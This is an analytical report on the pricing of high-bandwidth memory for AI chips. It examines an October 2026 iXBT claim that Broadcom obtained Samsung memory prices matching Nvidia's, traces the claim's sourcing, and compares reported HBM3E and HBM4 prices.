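# Broadcom's reported agreement with Samsung on memory prices matching Nvidia's

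## How AI chips get their memory, and who pays for it

Broadcom is an American semiconductor company that makes networking chips and, for a few very large customers, custom AI processors. The best known of these processors is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In October 2026, trade press reported that Broadcom had obtained the same memory prices from Samsung, the South Korean electronics group, as Nvidia, the largest seller of AI processors. These prices matter because memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. This memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of memory chips stacked vertically and placed right beside the processor. The research institute Epoch AI found that HBM made up about half of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 and roughly two-thirds by late 2025.

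### Why the processor waits for its memory

A language model consists of billions of stored numbers called weights. When a user sends a question, the processor first works through the whole text at once. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for many words, so its speed is limited by arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for every token it must fetch the weights again, together with a growing record of the conversation called the KV cache. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) calls this phase inherently memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units finish early and wait for more data from memory.

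Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Google's TPU 8i reads its memory at up to 8,601 gigabytes a second, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). By a rough calculation, one pass over the weights takes at least 16 milliseconds, which limits a single user on a single chip to about 61 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. A 128,000-token conversation would add a 43-gigabyte KV cache, based on figures in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), lowering the limit to about 47 tokens a second.

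Engineers express the same limit with the roofline model. A chip's throughput cannot exceed its peak arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth (the data delivered per second) multiplied by the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches, whichever is lower. TPU 8i peaks at 10.1 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Dividing that by its bandwidth shows that the chip must perform about 1,170 operations per byte before memory stops being the bottleneck. Writing an answer for one user takes about four operations per byte, since a byte holds two 4-bit weights and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition.

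Operators close much of this gap by answering hundreds of users together, so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. This doesn't help with the KV cache, because each user has a separate one. The gap has also been widening for years. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

Memory speed does not always limit performance. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, each serving one user at a time. Nvidia's L4 chip reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth and the much faster H100 only 27%, so more bandwidth would have helped far less than the simple calculation suggests. Training is also more often limited by arithmetic. The case for HBM depends on large models with many users, which Google and Nvidia's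 biggest customers run.

Such models need capacity as well as speed. DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, has 670 gigabytes of weights, and each user with a 32,000-token conversation adds a gigabyte, according to *BOOST* (2026), a paper on combining HBM with a server's ordinary memory. Storing the weights alone takes three TPU 8i chips, which have 288 gigabytes each.

### The stack and its generations

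HBM is built from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer thins the DRAM chips, piles up 8, 12 or 16 of them, and runs vertical wires through the silicon to carry power and data. A chip at the bottom, called the base die, connects the memory layers to the processor. Each finished pile is called a stack, and HBM is usually priced per stack.

HBM is fast mainly because each stack has more than a thousand data connections, so the individual connections need not be especially quick. A stack's bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. An ordinary circuit board cannot hold wiring that dense, so the stacks sit along the edges of the processor on a shared base of silicon or similar material (Patel, Xie and Bennett, *Scaling the Memory Wall*, 2025). Space along those edges is scarce, so the memory has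 to be stacked upwards. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack transfers 1,638 gigabytes a second, 32 times as much as the 51 of a 64-gigabyte module of standard server memory.

HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E are the three memory generations that matter for the 2026 and 2027 contracts. An HBM3E stack holds 24 to 36 gigabytes and transfers a little over 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software. HBM4 doubles the number of connections. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, specified up to 2 terabytes a second and 64 gigabytes for HBM4, and manufacturers have exceeded the standard's speed. In February Samsung (2026) announced mass production of HBM4 with up to 3.3 terabytes a second. That maximum assumes each connection runs at 13 gigabits a second. At 11.7 gigabits, which Samsung calls its consistent speed, the total works out to 3.0 terabytes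 a second. In May Samsung (2026) began sending customers samples of HBM4E, with mass production to follow on the customers' schedules.

| | HBM3E | HBM4 | HBM4E (Samsung) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data connections per stack | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Capacity per stack | 24 GB (8 layers) to 36 GB (12 layers) | 24 to 36 GB from Samsung in 12 layers; up to 64 GB in the standard | 48 GB (12 layers); 32 and 64 GB planned |
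| Bandwidth per stack | just over 1.2 TB/s | 2 TB/s in the standard; up to 3.3 TB/s from Samsung | up to 3.6 TB/s |
| Stage reached | volume use | mass production at Samsung from February 2026 | samples from May 2026 |

Google's current chips use HBM3E, the older generation of memory. Ironwood, the seventh TPU, carries 192 gigabytes of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Google's two eighth-generation chips, announced in April 2026, also use HBM3E, Tom's Hardware reported. TPU 8t is for training models and TPU 8i is for running them. A TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes, equal to eight 36-gigabyte stacks, while Nvidia's competing Rubin processor has eight stacks of HBM4. "The same price as Nvidia" therefore has a definite meaning only when Broadcom and Nvidia are buying memory of the same generation, with the same number of layers and the same speed.

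### Three makers, one pool of factories

Three companies make the HBM in the leading AI chips: South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung, and America's Micron. SK hynix led the HBM3E generation and has been Nvidia's main supplier, while Samsung trailed. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues judged that all three makers lost more HBM to defects than they were used to with ordinary memory, and that Samsung lost the most. Taller stacks are more likely to fail because each added layer needs another bond. If 99% of bonds succeed, about 92% of eight-layer stacks work, but fewer than 90% of twelve-layer stacks do.

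Samsung recovered with HBM4, which it was the first to mass-produce. The Nation's *Samsung wins 'world's first' battle in HBM4 race* (2026) cites industry sources who said the chip had passed Nvidia's quality tests early. A month later, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) placed SK hynix and Samsung ahead of Micron in reaching the connection speeds Nvidia was asking for. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to take the largest share of HBM in 2027, followed by Broadcom.

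These makers cannot simply produce more HBM when AI companies ask for it, because HBM and ordinary DRAM share production lines and wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. Converting a line to HBM mainly means adding tools for the vertical wires and the tiny metal contacts between layers. But the wires take up room on each chip, and stacking spoils some of the output, so HBM needs far more silicon. Chiam and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly three times the wafer capacity per bit, rising to nearly four times with HBM4. Each extra gigabyte of HBM therefore uses silicon that could have made three or four gigabytes of memory for phones, laptops and servers.

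For years the makers accepted that trade because HBM earned much better margins. In 2026 the shortage pushed up ordinary DRAM prices so steeply that, by March, margins on ordinary DRAM had come close to, or even passed, those on HBM already under contract. Chiam and colleagues concluded that customers wanting additional HBM would probably have to pay more than their existing contract prices. Patel and Singh report that the International Energy Agency expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory makers therefore have little reason to offer discounts, so a favourable price for any buyer is worth a closer look.

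### From Google's design to a finished TPU

Several companies handle a TPU before it runs a model, and the memory enters the chain halfway along.

1. Google designs the architecture: what the chip computes, how its parts fit together and how thousands of chips connect. Peddie, in *Ironwood chetyorka*, describes Google as leading the overall design and keeping architectural control.
2. Broadcom turns that architecture into a chip a factory can make. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in 2023 that Google had primarily designed every TPU until then, with Broadcom contributing in varying degrees to the middle and later stages of design.
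3. Broadcom buys the HBM. SK hynix and Samsung have supplied it since the second TPU generation.
4. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, manufactures the processor. Packaging then joins processor and memory stacks into one unit.
5. Broadcom delivers the result, either to Google or to an outside user. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, describe both routes in the case of the AI company Anthropic, which buys some TPUs from Broadcom in finished racks and rents others through Google's cloud business.

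Google pays for the memory indirectly, through the price of the chip. According to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026), Broadcom adds 15 to 20% to the cost of the HBM it obtains. To avoid this markup, Google has begun buying HBM itself for some chips. Broadcom's argument for the arrangement is that it secures supply. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, quoted in CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success*, said the company had fully secured its capacity in advanced wafers, HBM and substrates (the boards on which chips are mounted) for 2026 through 2028.

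Broadcom no longer handles every TPU, because Google added a second partner, MediaTek of Taiwan, for the eighth generation. Press accounts disagree about which firm got which chip. Mujtaba's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* assigns the training chip, TPU 8t, to Broadcom and TPU 8i to MediaTek, while Counterpoint Research reverses the two. Tan's remarks on Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call favour Counterpoint's version. He said that Broadcom had begun production shipments of TPU 8i for Google, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. So the TPUs that count towards Broadcom's memory bill are Ironwood and TPU 8i, which has 288 gigabytes of memory.

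The TPU is Google's product. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes TPUs as chips developed by Google, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts their memory as Google's demand, with Broadcom as design partner. Some coverage calls the TPU Broadcom's chip, including Stocktwits' *Broadcom Inks Deal With Google For Custom TPUs, AI Infra*, which refers to "Broadcom's TPUs". The mistake is understandable, since Broadcom ships the chips and collects the money for them. But Broadcom cannot decide alone to sell more TPUs, however cheaply it buys memory.

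Nvidia's chain is shorter. It designs its own processors, known as GPUs, buys the HBM for them, has TSMC make them, and sells them under its own name on the open market, often in complete systems that include networking. If memory prices fall, Nvidia can keep the saving or cut its own prices, while any saving Broadcom makes reaches Google only to the extent that their contract provides for it.

### Kinds of price and kinds of promise

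News about memory mixes contract prices, which makers and regular customers negotiate for deliveries over months or years, with spot prices, which buyers pay for memory available immediately. In a shortage, spot prices can rise far above contract prices. HBM sells almost entirely under contract, so a jump in spot prices for ordinary DRAM does not change what Nvidia or Broadcom pays for HBM that week, but it does give the maker more bargaining power at the next negotiation.

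A long-term agreement covers several years and may fix quantities, prices or both, or leave the price to be negotiated later. Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to US investors dated April 6, announced a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs for Google, and a supply assurance agreement for networking and other components that runs up to 2031. Broadcom did not disclose prices or quantities for either agreement.

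A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement that two parties intend to cooperate. It usually doesn't oblige either party to buy or deliver anything until they sign a binding contract.

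## The October 2026 report and its sources

The claim that Broadcom pays Samsung the same memory prices as Nvidia rests on one short article on iXBT, a Russian technology news site. On October 3, an iXBT writer with the byline MPAK (2026) stated as fact in *Nvidia теперь не уникальна* ("Nvidia is no longer unique") that Broadcom had obtained these prices. MPAK reasoned that no company gets such prices for nothing, so Broadcom must be about to sell an enormous quantity of its products, particularly TPUs.

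The rest of the article concerns Anthropic. MPAK described it as Broadcom's likely largest customer in 2027, with plans for 5 gigawatts of TPU computing that year and 10 gigawatts in 2028. Hock Tan had given those figures a month earlier on Broadcom's September earnings call, according to *博通电话会最关键的一个问题*, a summary of the call by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The figures are evidence of demand for TPUs, but they don't support the price claim. MPAK never mentions Google and describes TPUs as Broadcom's own chips.

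### Where the trail ends

MPAK credits a post on X and Wccftech, an English-language hardware news site. Searches in English and Korean found neither the post nor the Wccftech article, and no Korean newspaper report or analyst note making the same claim. They also found no public comment from Samsung, Broadcom or Nvidia. The Wccftech article may well exist, since MPAK linked to it, but so far the claim can be traced back only to iXBT.

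The two sources may also be a single source, because Wccftech often writes up other people's claims and could have taken this one from the X post. In July 2026, Zafar (2026) relayed an account of Samsung's work on a TPU component in the Wccftech article *Samsung Reportedly Outsources Google's TPU I/O Late-Stage Design, Says Report*, and noted that the bank JPMorgan disputed it. Later that month, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) cited Wccftech for memory cost estimates that came from the brokers GF Securities and Bernstein. The October claim could therefore have come from an analyst with industry contacts or from an anonymous account without any. Zafar's headline included the hedges "reportedly" and "says report". If Wccftech's October article was hedged in the same way, MPAK left the hedges out.

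### What the article leaves out

MPAK's article is a few paragraphs long and omits nearly everything that would let a reader judge the deal:

- The price. MPAK gives no figure for either company.
- The HBM generation. MPAK writes only of "memory" and "memory chips", although current TPUs and Nvidia's Rubin use different generations.
- Whether the price covers ordinary DRAM. Google has put memory at over 75% of the cost of a server's parts, according to TrendForce's *Google Says Memory Tops 75% of Server BOM* (2026). Broadcom sells some TPUs in finished racks, so it may need ordinary memory as well as HBM.
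- The volume. MPAK writes of a "huge" amount of memory, without a number of stacks or gigabytes.
- The duration. The price could hold for one quarter or for five years.
- What Broadcom paid before. Without that, nobody outside the companies can tell whether its costs fell.

### Three meanings of "the same price"

A claim that two buyers pay equal prices means little unless it specifies whether they pay the same price per stack, the same price per gigabyte, or prices that follow the same formula as the market moves. Prices per stack and per gigabyte both match only when the two companies buy stacks of equal capacity. TrendForce reported a Bernstein forecast that HBM4 would rise to $53 per gigabyte by 2027. At that rate, a 36-gigabyte stack costs $1,908 and a 24-gigabyte stack costs $1,272. If Samsung instead charged $1,908 for every stack, a buyer of 24-gigabyte stacks would pay $79.50 per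 gigabyte, 50% more, which no buyer would knowingly accept.

The pricing formula matters more in a contract that lasts several years. A contract can tie the price of HBM to that of ordinary DRAM instead of fixing it. Suppose Nvidia and Broadcom both pay $500 a stack today, but Nvidia's price is fixed and Broadcom's follows the DRAM market. If DRAM then rises by 30%, Broadcom pays $650 while Nvidia still pays $500. A most-favoured-customer clause, in which the seller promises that no other buyer will pay less, would protect Broadcom against this. There is no evidence that Broadcom has one.

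Suppliers can raise prices even after a contract is signed. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that server makers had raised prices by up to 45% months after customers signed contracts. Those contracts were for servers, not HBM, but the same memory shortage caused the increases.

Nvidia may not be a useful benchmark for the price of HBM3E, the memory in today's TPUs, because Samsung may have had only a small Nvidia contract for Broadcom to match. SamMobile (2025) noted in December that Samsung had lost out to SK hynix and Micron in supplying HBM3E to Nvidia. Later generations could also be hard to compare. *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (Amir, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced its own custom HBM in September 2026, and that almost no other company may buy it. If Nvidia moves its orders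 to a custom product, Broadcom will have no identical stack to check its price against.

Payment terms can also make real costs differ when prices are the same. A buyer that pays a year in advance is in effect lending the supplier money, which at 8% interest adds about 8% to the real cost of each stack. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, described billion-dollar deals Nvidia made to reserve capacity with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts. None of those deals is for memory, but if Nvidia has a similar arrangement with Samsung, Broadcom could pay the same price per stack and still get a better or worse deal than Nvidia.

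### Why parity need not mean a cut

"The same prices as Nvidia" describes only Broadcom's position relative to Nvidia, so Broadcom could be paying less than before, the same or more. Suppose Nvidia used to pay $500 a stack and Broadcom paid $600, a 20% premium. If Nvidia's price is still $500, matching it saves Broadcom $100 a stack, or 17%. If Nvidia's price has risen to $600, Broadcom pays the same as before. If it has risen to $700, Broadcom pays 17% more.

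If Broadcom's old premium was *p* and Nvidia's price has risen by *g*, Broadcom's price changes by (1 + *g*) / (1 + *p*) − 1. Its price falls only if the old premium was larger than Nvidia's increase. Because memory is so scarce, Broadcom's price is more likely to rise. In August 2026 Nvidia was reportedly raising its own prices because of memory costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*. Parity would still save Broadcom money if its price rose. In the $700 example, a buyer still paying the 20% premium would pay $840, which is $140 more per stack.

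Broadcom may never have paid more than Nvidia. SamMobile reported in December 2025 that half of Samsung's HBM4 would go to Broadcom and the rest to Nvidia. If that was right, Samsung was treating the two as equally large customers ten months before MPAK's article, and may have been charging them similar prices all along. The October article would then have disclosed an existing arrangement.

### From the price to the number of TPUs

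MPAK's argument about TPU sales is brief. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Samsung gives its best price only to customers that order very large quantities.
2. Nvidia's price is Samsung's best price.
3. Broadcom has obtained that price, so it must have ordered very large quantities.
4. Broadcom needs the memory mainly for TPUs, so it must be planning very large TPU sales.

The argument is close to circular as MPAK presents it. MPAK gives huge orders as the reason for the price in its subheading, but takes the price as a sign of huge orders in the text. It cites no figure for Broadcom's memory purchases to support either claim.

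Step 2 is also an assumption. Nvidia buys more HBM than anyone, which should help it bargain, but it also asks for faster HBM4 than the industry standard requires, and faster memory can cost more. Matching Nvidia's prices would be favorable treatment only if Nvidia pays less than other buyers for the same memory.

Parity would also be a little surprising if volume alone set prices, because Nvidia is the larger buyer and should still get the lower price. It would be less surprising if Samsung looks only at its own sales, because Nvidia buys much of its HBM from SK hynix.

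Even a very large memory order would not show how many TPUs Broadcom will sell. SemiAnalysis attributed Broadcom's growing need for HBM to both the TPU and MTIA, Meta's custom AI chip, with a smaller addition from OpenAI's projects. A large order could also cover several years of production, so the quantity for any one year might be ordinary.

MPAK's conclusion is still probably right, because there is better evidence for it. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that Tan told analysts on the September earnings call that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" than its forecast implied. He said the forecast reflected the availability of data-centre sites and uncertain supplies. The call had already given listeners reason to expect very large TPU sales, and the price report adds little to that evidence.

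### Other reasons for an equal price

Samsung could have agreed to price parity as part of a wider bargain. In July 2026 the two companies signed an MOU on memory, chip manufacturing and packaging. StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom Expand Strategic Collaboration Across Memory and Foundry Technologies* (2026) reproduced it in edited form. Samsung had only begun talks on the contracts, according to 조's article in the South Korean *Financial News*, *삼성전자, 美브로드컴과 '5년간 2천억불 규모' 메모리·파운드리 협력* (2026). Memory prices were an obvious subject for those talks, and MPAK's article appeared ten weeks later.

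The timing fits a change across the industry. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) describes how memory makers have moved to larger and longer agreements with fewer customers. Such an agreement lets a maker build factories knowing that someone will buy the output, and the maker may accept a lower price in return. This explanation also involves a lot of memory, but spread over years, so it would not point to a surge in TPU sales in 2027.

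The gap between long-term and spot prices may be far larger than any gap between what Nvidia and Broadcom pay. NewMaxx (2026), in *Samsung Locks 70% of Memory Capacity Into 2031 Deals*, reposted an August Wccftech headline that put long-term HBM deals at a fifth of the spot price. The headline is no better sourced than the October claim, and little HBM trades on a spot market. But if it is roughly right, having a long-term contract matters much more than matching Nvidia's.

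Samsung also wants Broadcom's business for its foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs and trails far behind TSMC. Samsung markets memory, manufacturing and packaging as a single "turnkey" service, according to 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24. It could therefore give up some profit on memory to win foundry orders. Reuters judged in July that Broadcom's orders could help Samsung fill its advanced factories and narrow the gap with TSMC, as 박 (2026) recounted in *브로드컴 AI 매출 1160억달러 전망…삼성전자 HBM·파운드리 '기회'*.

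Samsung probably could not afford a large discount. JPMorgan, cited in the same August article, expected memory to make up 90 to 95% of Broadcom's purchases from Samsung over five years, and foundry wafers only 5 to 10%. Applied to the $200 billion that the two companies named in their MOU, that is $180 to $190 billion of memory and $10 to $20 billion of foundry work. A 5% discount on the memory would cost Samsung $9 billion or more, which is 45 to 95% of the foundry revenue it was meant to attract. A 1% discount would cost a little under $2 billion, which is easier to justify.

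Samsung's foundry was also starting to need new customers less. Reuters reported in August that Samsung had raised prices by up to 15% on new orders for some advanced processes, because TSMC was short of capacity and customers were looking elsewhere. Samsung may still want Broadcom because its name would attract other customers, and could accept a loss for that. But foundry business is unlikely to be the reason for a large cut in memory prices.

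The shortage may be the simplest explanation. Sellers offer volume discounts because a big order fills factory capacity that might otherwise sit idle. When every factory is full, a seller that gives one buyer a discount gives up the higher price another would have paid. On the day MPAK's article appeared, TweakTown's *RAM shortages to last through 2028, Samsung and Micron reiterate* (2026) reported that both makers expected the shortage to continue through at least 2028. Under those conditions, Samsung might charge all its large customers about the same high price, and Broadcom would then have parity because Nvidia had lost its advantage.

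In a shortage, buyers may also care less about the price than about getting the memory at all. Samsung and SK hynix have to divide their HBM among Nvidia's systems, the custom chips that Broadcom helps make and other AI customers, as TechRepublic's *Broadcom's AI Chip Guidance Raises APAC Supply-Chain Questions* pointed out. Broadcom could be better off paying a high price for a guaranteed quantity than a low price for whatever Samsung had left.

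### Facts that would tell the explanations apart

These explanations can overlap, since a single contract could discount large orders, run for years and include foundry work. But they suggest different things about what other customers pay and what Broadcom has promised in return.

| Reason for parity | What smaller buyers would pay Samsung | What Broadcom's contract would probably contain |
|---|---|---|
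| Very large orders | more than Broadcom | minimum quantities, with lower prices at higher volumes |
| A wider multi-year agreement | as little as Broadcom, if they also commit for years | a long term, with quantities set for each year |
| Samsung's wish for foundry work | more, unless they also order Samsung wafers | a memory price that depends on wafer orders |
| The shortage | about the same as Broadcom and Nvidia | no discount, and a price that rises with the market |

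The price a smaller customer pays would be the most useful fact. If a company that buys far less HBM than Broadcom also pays what Nvidia pays, matching Nvidia's price is no evidence of huge orders, and MPAK's inference about TPUs fails at its first step. If smaller customers pay clearly more on contracts of similar length, the inference becomes much stronger. Broadcom's previous price would show whether its costs had fallen, and the quantities in the contract would allow an estimate of how many TPUs the memory could supply.

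## What Nvidia pays for memory

Neither Nvidia nor its suppliers publish HBM prices. Reports of what Samsung charges Nvidia for an HBM4 stack range from close to $500 to about $700, and almost all rely on unnamed people in the South Korean memory industry. "The same price as Nvidia" could therefore refer to figures as much as 40% apart. The course of the negotiations explains part of this range and casts doubt on the idea that Nvidia automatically gets the lowest price because it is the biggest buyer.

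### Samsung's discount on HBM3E

Samsung competed on price while it lagged behind SK hynix in HBM3E. In August 2025 it reportedly offered Nvidia HBM3E at 20 to 30% less than SK hynix charged, for use in the H20, a reduced-performance processor that Nvidia sold in China. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Passes NVIDIA HBM4 Sample Test* (2025), which relays the account from a Korean newspaper, adds that Nvidia wanted to test Samsung's HBM3E and HBM4 before settling a price with SK hynix. Even if Nvidia bought little from Samsung, the offer was useful in its price negotiations with SK hynix, which now had a rival that might pass the tests.

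Three months later the Korean business site Dealsite put SK hynix's 12-layer HBM3E in the mid-$300s per stack and Samsung's about 30% lower, or roughly $245 if SK hynix charged $350. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Targets HBM4 Price Parity with SK hynix* (2025) relays both of Dealsite's figures, which come from unnamed sources. If Broadcom matched Samsung's discounted price for the HBM3E in today's TPUs, it paid a low price by 2026 standards. Samsung had offered the discount to win back a customer when memory was easier to get, and by October 2026 it no longer needed to offer one.

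### SK hynix sets the price of HBM4

SK hynix negotiated first. TweakTown's *SK hynix 'drastically' raises next-gen HBM4 supply price* reported early on that the company was asking about $500 for a 12-layer HBM4 stack, some 70% more than for HBM3E. Later reports put the agreed price in the mid-$500s. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* (2025) suggests that the price rose partly because Nvidia was still asking its suppliers in September 2025 for faster memory than they had planned.

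Accounts differ on when the two companies reached agreement. Lahiri (2026), in *AI Gold Rush Lets Samsung Demand Premium For HBM4 Chips*, dates the price to August 2025. Deep News' *SK Hynix Gains Upper Hand in NVIDIA Negotiations* (2025) announced the end of the talks on November 5, with a price of about $560 a stack. The later date fits the other evidence better. In the third week of August Nvidia was reportedly still waiting for Samsung's test results, and on October 29 SK hynix confirmed that it had completed its 2026 HBM supply talks with key customers, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Posts Record 3Q Profit* (2025). That confirmation is the only one of these events that a party to the talks disclosed, and it did not name Nvidia or give a price. The August price may have been provisional.

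Despite its purchasing power, Nvidia accepted a 57% price increase, from $350 to $550 a stack. Dealsite's sources said SK hynix's production costs had risen by roughly 30%, mainly because it now paid TSMC to make the base die. SK hynix therefore earned a wider margin on each stack.

### Samsung asks for the same, then for more

Wang and Chen report in *Samsung races to seal HBM4 deal with Nvidia, targets early 2026 shipments* that Nvidia invited Samsung to negotiate a week after securing its 2026 supply from SK hynix. Samsung asked for the same price per stack as SK hynix because it believed its own HBM4 was faster and more efficient. Dealsite's industry sources thought Nvidia would have to agree, since it needed more HBM4 than SK hynix could deliver.

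The talks took longer than expected. In mid-December both makers were delivering paid samples to Nvidia, and TrendForce reported that the industry expected final volumes and prices in the first quarter of 2026. By then ordinary DRAM had become much more expensive, which gave Samsung a reason to ask for a higher price.

In February, as Samsung began mass production, Korean media reported that it was seeking about $700 a stack. Lahiri and Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Is More Expensive"...Nvidia Activates Two-Track HBM4 Strategy* both describe this as 20 to 30% more than the previous generation, HBM3E. That would put HBM3E at $540 to $580, but Samsung had reportedly been charging about $245 and SK hynix about $350. The percentage does fit a comparison with SK hynix's HBM4 price, since $700 is 27% more than $550. Most likely, somebody confused a premium over a competitor with a premium over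 an older product, though HBM3E prices may also have risen in the meantime.

At about the same time, Notebookcheck reported a much lower price, saying that "Nvidia and other clients" were paying Samsung close to $500 for its first commercial HBM4. If that phrase is accurate, Samsung's customers were already paying roughly equal prices eight months before the October report about Broadcom, and matching Nvidia's price was not unusual. However, the phrase comes from a single loosely worded sentence that doesn't name the other clients.

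Prices per gigabyte make the generations easier to compare. The table is based on an assumed capacity of 36 gigabytes for every stack and uses $350 and $550, the midpoints of the reported price ranges. All its stack prices come from unnamed sources.

| 12-layer stack | Price per stack | Price per gigabyte | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E, Samsung | about $245 | $6.80 | TrendForce, from Dealsite |
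| HBM3E, SK hynix | about $350 | $9.70 | TrendForce, from Dealsite |
| HBM4, SK hynix | about $550 | $15.30 | Wang and Chen; Lahiri |
| HBM4, Samsung (low report) | close to $500 | $13.90 | Notebookcheck |
| HBM4, Samsung (high report) | about $700 | $19.40 | Lahiri; Asia Business Daily |

No report shows that Nvidia signed a contract at $700. Lahiri describes that figure as Samsung's negotiating position, while Asia Business Daily treats it as the approximate price of a product already shipping. For a Rubin processor with eight memory stacks, the low and high reported prices differ by a total of $1,600.

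### Samsung's margin and its share of the orders

Lahiri reports that Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated that a $700 price could give Samsung an operating margin of 50 to 60% on HBM4. That implies a cost of $280 to $350 per stack. With the same cost, the margin would be 36 to 49% at SK hynix's price of $550 and 30 to 44% at $500.

Samsung's costs have probably fallen since then. The share of its HBM4 that works reportedly rose from below 60% in February to 80% in August, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026). If Wakasugi assumed that 60% worked, and all costs are spread over the working stacks, the cost of each falls by a quarter, to between $210 and $263. Samsung could then sell at $500 and keep 47 to 58% of the price, almost the share it would have kept at $700 in February. It could therefore afford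 to give Broadcom a low price, though it has little reason to during the shortage.

Nvidia's average price also depends on how much it buys from each maker. Analysts cited by Lahiri expected SK hynix to supply about 70% of Nvidia's HBM4, Samsung about 30% and Micron none. Asia Business Daily put SK hynix's share in the mid-50s, but that figure seems to describe the whole HBM4 market rather than Nvidia's orders, so both could be right. If Nvidia split its orders 70/30 and paid SK hynix $550 a stack and Samsung $700, its average price would be $595. If Broadcom matched Nvidia's price at Samsung, it would then pay $105 a stack more than Nvidia's average.

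### Where Nvidia's bargaining power comes from

The obvious source of Nvidia's leverage with memory makers is its volume. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than double that of a year earlier, and most of the products behind that revenue contain HBM. Every memory maker has to consider what Nvidia will order when planning its factories.

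Nvidia also commits early, as shown by company disclosures rather than anonymous sources. Its supply-related commitments, or promises to buy components and reserve capacity, were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to the finance chief's commentary, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. By August 2026 they had reached $279 billion. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026), a Yonhap news agency report, attributes that total mainly to long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put the commitments at $390 billion.

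Such promises give memory makers the assured demand they want before building factories, and leave Nvidia's rivals less capacity to buy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* describes this effect as a deliberate part of Nvidia's procurement strategy. It adds that before Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive, he had apparently begun to doubt that the strategy could last.

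Nvidia probably pays some of its memory bill in advance, but nobody has documented how much. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of the company's quarterly filing, lists $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements, about 7% of the commitments at that date. The filing doesn't separate memory makers from other suppliers, so the amount paid to them is unknown. TrendForce's *SK hynix Posts Record 2Q Results but Misses Estimates* (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that SK hynix takes customer deposits under its long-term agreements, and notes that Korean media believe Nvidia is among the customers.

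These promises can be expensive. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 for H20 inventory and purchase obligations after the US government began requiring export licences for that chip. A customer that ordered memory only as needed would not have had to pay for chips it could no longer sell. Part of any discount Nvidia receives therefore compensates it for this risk, and another buyer would have to take on similar risk to deserve the same price.

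Nvidia can also choose between suppliers, but less freely than it could in 2025. While Samsung was trying to win back Nvidia's business, Nvidia could use Samsung's offers to bargain with SK hynix. Once Nvidia needed the output of both, Samsung could ask for SK hynix's price and then for more. In a shortage, a second supplier still protects Nvidia if the other fails to deliver, but does much less to lower the price.

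### What SemiAnalysis found

The strongest claim that Nvidia buys memory cheaply comes from SemiAnalysis, which wrote in April 2026 that memory makers give Nvidia "Very Very Preferred" DRAM pricing, well below what the rest of the market pays, including hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centres). SemiAnalysis did not publish the size of the discount. Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026) reports the claim and the firm's estimates for the wider market. SemiAnalysis estimated that memory would take about 30% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024. It also estimated that contract prices for LPDDR5, a low-power DRAM that Nvidia puts beside its server processors, had more than tripled since early 2025, and that LPDDR5 would probably cost over $10 a gigabyte on the open market that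 quarter.

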